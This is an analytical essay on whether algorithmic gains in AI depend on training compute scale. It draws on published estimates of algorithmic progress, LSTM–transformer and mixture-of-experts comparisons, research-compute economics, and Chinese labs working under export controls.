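Designers can train and test ternary networks on GPUs to find out whether they are good enough before building a ternary chip. It is harder to tell whether the chip would save enough to justify its cost. It would have to compete with 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips already run at full speed and which also works for training.

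## Algorithmic gains that grow with the amount of compute

Number formats and sparse layers make an algorithm depend on the kind of chip it runs on. An algorithm's benefit can also depend on the amount of compute, even when every chip is the same. A new method might need half as much arithmetic as the old one in a small training run but only a tenth as much in a large one. Anyone who measured its benefit in the large run would credit the algorithm with a gain that came partly from having more hardware.

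### A halving every eight months

Most estimates of algorithmic progress leave out this possibility. The best known comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, for which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues gathered test results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted the usual scaling law with one addition, which is that weights and training tokens become more effective every year:

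L = A/(N·e^(nt))^α + B/(D·e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly rates of improvement for weights and tokens. The fit omits the floor L₀ because the data gave only a poor estimate of it. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at the combined rate n + d. The estimated halving time is 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which compounds to a factor of 22,000 over about ten years. The compute that developers used grew about a million-fold over a similar period, so it contributed more than better algorithms did.

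The equation assumes that a year of progress brings the same proportional gain at every scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted the data almost as well, so the data are not enough to show whether the assumption is right. They warned that no pair of models in their collection showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold, and that some recent inventions may do little for small models.

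A later estimate doesn't resolve this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and found progress somewhat faster than the earlier figure, but broadly consistent with it. But developers built these models while training budgets were rising quickly, so a gain that grows with compute looks much like one that grows with time.

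Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that laboratories choose their budgets knowing how good their methods are, which can bias the estimates. If laboratories with better methods tend to use less data, the fit underestimates how much data helps and overestimates progress over time. The fitted exponent for data was only 0.04, while experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Dividing by the larger exponent would make the estimated rate of progress about nine times slower, with a halving every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons and the bias could also go the other way. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the method estimated 93% when better laboratories used less data and 16.5% when they used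 more.

### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single multiplier with a function. Suppose that with compute C the old method reaches a loss of aC^(−α) above the floor, and the new method reaches bC^(−β). The compute-equivalent gain f(C) is the factor by which the new method can cut the budget and still match the old one:

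aC^(−α) = b(C/f)^(−β)

Rearranging gives C/f = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β), and therefore

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

The gain is constant only if α = β, because C cancels only in that case. If α/β is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. With the same ratio, a method that halves the compute needed to match a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP would reduce the compute needed to match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor of 80. For runs smaller than about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, the gain is below 1 and the old method is better.

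If the performance of two algorithms follows power laws in compute with different exponents, the two curves always cross at some amount of compute, and the ranking of the algorithms reverses there. Such a reversal is the best evidence that progress in algorithms and hardware is coupled. Because the advantage of one algorithm over the other changes with compute, a single multiplier for "effective compute" is right at only one scale.

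The measured gain also depends on which method's budget is fixed. The function above fixes the old method's budget. If we instead fix the new method's budget at 10²⁴ FLOP, the old method in the same example would need more compute by a factor of about 240, instead of 80, to catch up. These two measures correspond to the two matches in Christiano's chess example, and they agree only when the gain doesn't depend on scale.

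### Transformers and LSTMs at increasing scale

Gundlach and colleagues first measured individual improvements on a transformer with 3.6 million weights by removing one at a time. Normalizing the numbers before each layer instead of after gave a 1.87-fold gain. Using the optimizer AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17. Changing how the step size shrinks during training made a difference of less than 5%.

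The combined gain from these changes was smaller than the product of their individual gains. For four of the changes made since 2017, the product was 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33 (or 2.7 when comparing individual training curves instead of fitted ones). Including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, the recurrent network that came before it, raises the product to 21.7 and the measured gain to 7.9. Removing one part from a training setup whose other parts suit it exaggerates how much that part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T.

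They then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted a curve to the best results at each compute budget.

| Network | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 · C^(−0.067) |
| Transformer with 2017-style parts | 74.9 · C^(−0.089) |
| Transformer with modern parts | 86.2 · C^(−0.093) |

For the LSTM and the modern transformer, α/β is about 0.72, so tenfold more compute nearly doubles the gain. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss, which it reached with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss. All these gains are measured in operations, so they don't include the transformer's advantage in running in parallel on a GPU.

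The curves for the two transformers are almost parallel, and changing the optimizer also made little difference to the slope. Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements made since 2017 as independent of scale. This is a reasonable simplification, but if the small difference between the two transformers' exponents is real, the combined gain from these improvements would rise from about 1.1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 2 at 10²² FLOP.

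Earlier evidence on whether architecture changes the scaling exponent is mixed. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that it hardly does, while Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in models of speech sounds.

### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's

A gain can also grow with compute when the architecture stays the same. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network, with the number of weights growing in proportion to compute^0.73. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that weights and training tokens should grow in about equal proportion. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to using small models, leaving the weights that represent individual tokens out of the count, and keeping the warm-up period the same length in every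 run.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and calculate how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. The table applies their formulas to three budgets.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule: weights and tokens | Chinchilla's rule: weights and tokens | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion and 12 billion | 0.6 billion and 26 billion | 1.2 |
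| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion and 43 billion | 5.8 billion and 370 billion | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion and 140 billion | 41 billion and 4 trillion | 18 |

Kaplan's rule is nearly as good as Chinchilla's at modest compute budgets, including those where Kaplan and colleagues tested it, but becomes very wasteful at larger ones. Chinchilla's rule requires no change to the chip, kernel or network design, yet its value depends almost entirely on how much compute the developer has.

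The last row probably exaggerates the historical gain, because developers did not follow Kaplan's rule exactly. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, had 540 billion weights and 1.44 training tokens per weight. Kaplan's rule would have called for over two trillion weights and far fewer tokens. The same scaling law gives a gain of about 3.6 with PaLM's actual numbers, compared with 26 from the formula for Kaplan's rule. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had used a different calculation and got gains of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of PaLM.

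### The estimate for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the total gain over the LSTM is a factor of 3,360.

| Change | Factor | Share of the gain on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts layers and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |

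The two changes whose gains depend on scale therefore make up 88% of the total. The estimate of 3,360 corresponds to progress of about 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 for the eight-month halving. It falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions might explain this gap, as might errors in the extrapolation.

The total gain is also calculated with the new model's budget fixed, which gives a larger figure than fixing the old model's budget. The published curves reproduce the roughly 1,300-fold gain from the LSTM to a well-balanced 2017-style transformer only if the transformer's budget is fixed at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and the gain is how many times more compute the LSTM needs to match it. If the LSTM has that budget instead, the same curves show the transformer matching it with less compute by a factor of about 230.

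Without more compute, the share of progress lost would have been smaller than the 88% figure suggests. Even at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a millionth of the 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of around 20-fold, which is more than a third of the full gain on a logarithmic scale. A developer limited to that budget would still have benefited from the transformer, but much less. They also point out that a 20-fold gain is smaller than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would deliver in ten years, so the common belief that algorithms have improved faster than hardware may hold only for large training runs.

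### Progress against one baseline and none against another

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Suppose developers train a new mixture-of-experts transformer each year with about four times as much compute as the year before, but keep the same design and invent nothing new. Compared with LSTMs, the transformers' efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger budget. Compared with ordinary dense transformers, it stays at 2 (the gain Gundlach and colleagues assume for mixture-of-experts layers), so the growth rate is zero.

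The 63% reflects growth in hardware and does not show that researchers keep finding better algorithms. Measurements with a fixed target avoid confusing the two. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, so their factor of 44 could not rise merely because later networks were larger. But the factor applies only at that level of accuracy, and it can miss inventions that help mainly above it.

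### Doubts about the extrapolation

The largest models in these experiments needed on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about 100,000 times as much compute. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI about the first version of the paper, called this "heroically extrapolating" and noted that scale dependence might change with scale. Kaplan's rule is a reason for caution, since it also came from a good fit to models that were too small.

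The total gain is very sensitive to the scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% up and down, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP the same. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the transformer and the change of scaling rule still accounted for most of it in every case.

Poor tuning could also have held back the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the step size separately for each kind of network and checked that a two-layer LSTM was worse than their one-layer version, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search at every size might have produced a steeper curve. Danieli and colleagues' adapted LSTM had lower perplexity than their transformer. That result is hard to reconcile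 with a thousandfold penalty for recurrent networks in general, though the penalty may still apply to the original LSTM design.

The tests may also understate the gain from the transformer, because every training sequence was only 128 tokens long and transformers are thought to be better than recurrent networks at using long texts.

### Mixture-of-experts layers and optimizers

Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers from earlier papers instead of testing it, and assumed it was constant. That factor may be too low. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion weights and found that the gain over dense transformers rises with compute as a power law. They predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts for each token. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts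 model with 17.5 billion weights, 0.85 billion of them used per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion weights on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

The check is good evidence for the size of the gain at one budget, but weaker evidence for how the gain grows, which depends on the curves that Tian and colleagues fitted to their other models. Other estimates vary widely. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the example of a 40% saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, a gain of a factor of about 1.7. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites another paper's estimate of a factor of 20 at the same budget. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant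 in the scaling law rather than the exponent, so the gain would hardly grow with compute.

If the gain from mixture-of-experts layers were 7 and scale-dependent, the total for 2023 would rise from 3,360 to about 11,800, and the share from scale-dependent changes would rise from 88% to 97%. This would overstate the historical gain, because the design that Tian and colleagues tested is newer than the models of 2023. But it suggests that the next decade's accounts of progress will have to treat mixture-of-experts layers like the transformer. All these figures count only arithmetic, not the extra memory and communication that experts require.

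Some gains shrink with scale, as in the formula when α is larger than β. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that the best alternatives to AdamW were only 1.1 times as efficient for models with 1.2 billion weights, less of an advantage than they had for smaller models. Many of the larger speedups in earlier papers came from comparing a well-tuned new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) describes one comparison in which Muon was up to twice as efficient as AdamW, and another in which the saving in training data shrank as models grew. The gain from filtering training data may also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps when there is little compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

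An optimizer whose advantage shrinks as compute grows can look like a breakthrough in a university laboratory but make no difference to a frontier model. Here too, the ranking of methods changes with the amount of compute, but more compute favours the older method.

### Gains that hold in small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked for improvements that don't need large amounts of compute. From published results, they estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. In English-to-German translation, for example, the base transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and did better than an older system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. They classed the transformer and mixture-of-experts layers as "compute-dependent", and normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention as "compute-independent".

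They then added several of these methods to a small copy of GPT-2 at two sizes, and measured how many training steps each version needed to match the original. (Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing keys and values.)

| Method added | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
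| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three above together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A combined gain of almost 3.5 in such a small model shows that some algorithmic progress is available to people with very little compute. FlashAttention's benefit hardly appears in the table because it saves time rather than operations. FlashAttention shortened training by about a fifth for the smaller model and a third for the larger one.

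However, the label "compute-independent" fits these results poorly, because the combined gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped long before the models had finished learning, but the table gives no reason to expect a factor of 3.5 in a large model. The reported gain for sparse attention at 110 million weights is also puzzling, because the loss was lower than the original's (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition. If the loss is right, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful between the two sizes, and the evidence that the gain depends on scale is stronger than Sanderson and colleagues suggest.

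Their results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who also found modest gains from normalization and rotary encoding in small models. The two groups differ mostly in emphasis. Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, wrote for Epoch AI that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain.

### How much of the gain came from better data

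A more basic problem with all the estimates based on past models is that training data improved along with the algorithms. By the central estimates in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the effectiveness of training tokens doubled every nine months, while the effectiveness of weights took about twelve years to double. Nearly all the estimated progress is thus in how much a model learns from each token, which could come from better algorithms or better text. The statistical evidence for this split between weights and tokens is weak, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of it.

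Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever compute doesn't explain, because most of it comes from better data. Developers went from training on lightly cleaned web pages to training on heavily filtered and partly synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about. Millidge adds that real algorithmic changes, such as new forms of attention and the optimizer Muon, had begun to contribute more by 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Data may also explain why models kept improving during a year when training compute barely grew, which scale dependence can't explain.

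Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) by swapping data and algorithms. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever collection resembled it most. Going from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was worth a factor of 12.0, and going from the GPT-2 recipe to that of OLMo-2, an open model, a factor of 3.7.

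Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding a score for the recipe to a score for the data explained 88% of the variation in benchmark results. This doesn't imply that the savings in compute multiply. The separate savings of 12.0 and 3.7 times would give 44 if multiplied, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 over six years. Either the gains overlap, or benchmark scores rise with compute in a way that makes it unreliable to convert them into compute savings. Dividing progress between data and algorithms can then double count gains, just as dividing it between hardware and algorithms can.

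The experiment also used small models, and Patel and Han expect the balance to change with scale. Poor text wastes a small network's limited capacity, while a large network can learn from much more of it and may run short of text if developers filter too strictly. The factor of 12 could therefore be smaller for frontier models.

The factor of 3.7 for algorithms, however, may leave out their main contribution. Patel and Han suggest that much of the work on model design since 2019 went into making large training runs possible, by preventing gradients from exploding and memory from running out. If an old recipe breaks down above a certain size, no amount of additional compute will let it match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value above that size. In a small experiment, where the old recipe still works, the same improvement may have a multiplier close to 1.

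## The compute needed to find better algorithms

An improvement that helps only in large training runs is hard to discover in small ones. More compute can therefore help researchers find new methods, as well as raise the value of those they already know. If the world's stock of chips stopped growing, laboratories could still run about as many experiments each year as before, and algorithms would presumably keep improving. It is harder to say how fast, and whether more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for the lack of additional chips.

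### Why research uses so much compute

Theory rarely predicts which changes to a network will help, so researchers train networks with and without each change and compare them. Small runs can rule out many bad ideas with little compute. The remaining ideas need larger tests, because their rankings can change with scale and some failures appear late in a run, as they did in 4-bit training.

These tests are a large expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' spending on research and development compute that went into training the models they released. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024. It was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that spent $141 million and $216 million over a year. Only part of the remainder went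 to the search for better algorithms, since it also covered generating training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than a long final run does, so their share of the operations performed is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

### What past inventions cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 methods used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each method, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips where the paper gave enough detail. The table shows five of the methods.

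| Method | Year | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's training state among chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | – |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | – |

A quarter of the methods took almost no operations to find. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so a few training steps are enough to test them, though some need a very large cluster for those steps. Among the other methods, the operations per method grew by a factor of 2.53 a year. Hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year, but compute per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3, so researchers were also spending more money.

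Barnett then counted how many of the methods would have fitted under a limit on compute. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The same data show a strong upward trend in compute that the average obscures. A limit of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what training GPT-2 took, would have allowed 21 of the 28 methods from before 2024 but none of the eight from 2024. The count for eight H100s excludes all the 2024 methods because the catalogue lists no hardware speed for them. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median method among those that need non-negligible compute to require 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and grants that limits at that level may slow progress.

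With fewer chips, researchers would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped bad ones sooner, so they may have needed less compute than they used. But papers leave out most failed ideas, so their compute figures can also be too low. If one idea in ten works and each failure uses as much compute as a success, finding one that works takes ten times the published figure. Many of the papers also lack a large-scale test, which someone else had to run later.

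Counting methods also treats them as equally important. The transformer took about a ten-thousandth as much compute to develop as predicting several tokens at once, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it accounts for most of the progress up to 2023. Eight GPUs were enough to discover it, although most of its benefit came later, in much larger runs. Finding a method can thus take far less compute than benefiting from it.

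### Researchers and experiments in one formula

Economists describe how one input can replace another with a production function. Let L be research labour, K the compute for experiments, and F the research effort that results:

F = [aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here, a sets the weight of labour, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result.

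Suppose a is 0.5 and K stays at 1, so one unit of labour gives an F of 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and F = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5). As L grows, 0.5/L shrinks towards zero and F approaches 2, so even unlimited labour can only double research effort. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and F = (0.5√L + 0.5)². Raising L from 1 to 100 increases F to 5.5², or about 30 times the research effort.

| σ | F with 10 times the labour | F with 100 times the labour | F with unlimited labour |
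|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The limit can be high, as the row for ρ = −0.2 shows. Tom Davidson used this value in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), where an unlimited supply of AI researchers speeds up progress about 30-fold, though getting even halfway to that limit would take roughly 14,000 times the labour. In a comment under the post, Davidson accepted an argument that ρ should be no lower than this because the ratio of labour to compute has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. He found the argument less convincing if research depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because the number of such experiments has not grown as raw compute has.

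Research continues after F reaches its limit. In the model of pace from the first section, with F in place of experiment compute and β set to 1, a constant F raises algorithmic efficiency by the same amount each year. Efficiency might go from 1 to 2, then to 3 and 4, so its annual growth rate would fall from 100% to 50% and then 33%. To keep the growth rate from falling, F would have to keep rising, and with a fixed stock of chips the increase would have to come from labour.

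### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the price of labour with the price of compute, and watched how the companies' mix of the two responded:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the average wage and r the price of compute. If compute becomes cheap relative to researchers and companies shift heavily towards it, σ is high. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

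The second version replaces raw compute, K, with the number of near-frontier experiments, E = xK/T. T is the compute used to train the company's models that year, and x is how many times smaller than a full-sized run an experiment can be and still predict that run's results. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

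The same history can support both answers. Suppose wages double, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and research compute per employee and the compute used in the largest training run both grow 1,000-fold. If σ is calculated for compute, its price relative to wages has fallen 20-fold and its use per employee has risen 1,000-fold, so σ is ln 1,000/ln 20, or about 2.3. If σ is calculated for frontier-sized experiments, each one now costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages, but the number per employee hasn't changed, so σ is 0.

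Choosing between the two versions requires knowing whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and the data can't show that. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute in 2024 as on its final training runs. The size of this ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ if the ratio stayed constant, but a change over the decade would.

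The first estimate isn't robust either. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020 on, and to 0.89, slightly within the range for complements, when they calculated compute prices differently. The second estimate stayed far below 1 in all their tests.

Better algorithms might relieve the compute shortage, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this to argue that progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. The argument holds if a small, weak model is enough to test an idea. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a laboratory can now train 700 models at GPT-2's level with the compute that one took in 2019. The saving disappears if an experiment must be nearly as large as the best current model, because the laboratory uses the better algorithm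 to make that model stronger rather than to train it with less compute.

No later estimate has resolved the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI replacing human researchers but leaves experiment compute for future work. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill want laboratories to test the question directly, for example by giving teams different amounts of compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, a survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. I doubt we would learn much from this survey. In the formula above, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2, and that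 difference is too small for a manager to judge. The two cases differ clearly only when labour grows tenfold or more, which few managers have seen happen with compute held fixed.

AI agents could soon provide that much labour, but they also run on chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the stock of chips is fixed, using more of them to run agents leaves fewer for experiments.

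Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that, for AI progress to accelerate without more chips or people, each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from models that had improved by 16 points, or about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, though the gain per point seems to be rising. Returns to more agent labour also diminished quickly in a test by the evaluation group METR, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

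### How scale dependence changes the forecast

If many past improvements gave larger gains at larger scale, the historical rate of progress overstates how quickly algorithms would improve with a fixed amount of compute. Forethought estimates the difference using an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient at the amounts of compute developers actually used, but only 155 times as efficient at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute needed for a given result therefore halved about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, so progress at fixed compute would be even slower without another improvement that large.

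Forethought also argues that scale dependence could raise the forecast. Each level of compute may make a different set of improvements possible, in which case results at 10¹⁸ FLOP are little guide to what researchers could find at 10²⁷. If the stock of chips grew for years and then stopped, researchers might still have many improvements left to find at the new scale. I think this justifies widening the range of forecasts rather than raising it, since a new scale could also offer little to find. Forethought calls the matter uncertain and relies partly on analogies, such as the human brain being roughly a scaled-up primate brain.

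More compute also makes it easier to notice methods whose advantage grows with scale. A researcher may miss such a method in a small run, where it may be only slightly better than a carefully tuned old one, but in a large run even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM. Forethought suggests that more compute can therefore partly replace research taste, the ability to guess which ideas will work.

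The reply from Cunningham and colleagues concerns why so many past improvements favoured large runs. They start with an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until compute grows too. With T at 100, capability is 10,000. In a world like this, brilliant research on a fixed stock of chips would soon stop paying off.

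But researchers may have found methods for large runs because they expected large runs. While compute budgets were growing several-fold a year, a method that helped only at small scale would soon have been useless to a leading laboratory. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more incentive to look for ways to get more from runs of the same size. Economists call this effect of incentives on innovation directed technical change. The past rate of algorithmic progress at fixed compute would then be too low an estimate of the future rate, because few of the best-funded researchers were trying to improve it.

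This is plausible, and such methods exist. Filtering training data, for instance, seems to help most when compute is scarce. But universities and phone makers have worked with small compute budgets for years, so the easiest of these improvements may already be known. The transformer's inventors also didn't need a large training run to find it. Laboratories may have adopted methods that scaled well more than they set out to invent them. Nobody has measured how much faster small-scale methods would improve if the leading laboratories worked on them.

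### Laboratories with fewer chips

Chinese companies come closest to a real test, because US export controls limit which chips they can buy. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), an account of visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories, argues that scarcity led to better methods. China had about an eighth of America's AI compute, yet its models were only six to eight months behind, whereas scaling laws would have predicted a gap of more than two years. The account estimates that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as those laws predict.

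DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, compresses the stored keys and values in a transformer by 93%, and it spread through the Chinese industry within a year. Saving memory is an obvious goal for a company short of chips, so this looks like directed technical change. But the discovery still took a lot of compute. By Barnett's count, the work in the paper that introduced it used 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 80 times as much as training GPT-2.

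The four- to sevenfold advantage also doesn't come entirely from the laboratories' own inventions. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay close to them by inventing better methods, copying others' methods, or training on the answers of stronger models (distillation). Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation alone reduces the compute needed several-fold, which could explain much of the advantage Huxiu describes. But someone else must first use the compute to train the stronger model. Epoch AI doubts that scarce compute makes companies more inventive overall, because most major advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of it.

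Copying other companies' ideas hasn't removed the need for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai could learn from the leading AI companies which ideas work, but they still used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs.

The shortage became worse in late 2026. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reported on November 17 that Chinese companies were releasing improved models more slowly and turning to applications for growth. DeepSeek had begun limiting conversations on November 15 to save computing power. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes a US rule announced on November 16 that bars overseas data centres from using advanced AI chips to serve companies based in China. DeepSeek's limits started before that announcement, so the rule can't have been their only cause.

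The slowdown is consistent with the view that compute limits research, but training new models also takes chips, so a company short of chips could release fewer models without having fewer ideas. American companies have also been restricting access to their models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If Chinese progress slows further in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how much is due to a shortage of chips and how much to reduced access to the answers of stronger models.

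### Export controls and limits on training runs

In 2025 Barnett wrote that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already had enough chips for the research. This is less convincing now that developing new methods takes more compute. If researchers and near-frontier experiments are complements, controls will slow research no matter how many researchers a country has. If labour can replace raw compute, a country can partly offset the shortage by hiring more researchers, though it will still have fewer chips for using what they discover.

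A cap on the size of training runs, by contrast, need not reduce the stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's formula E = xK/T, the number of near-frontier experiments (E) rises if the size of training runs (T) is held down while the stock of chips (K) grows. A cap by itself could therefore speed up the search for methods that work within it.

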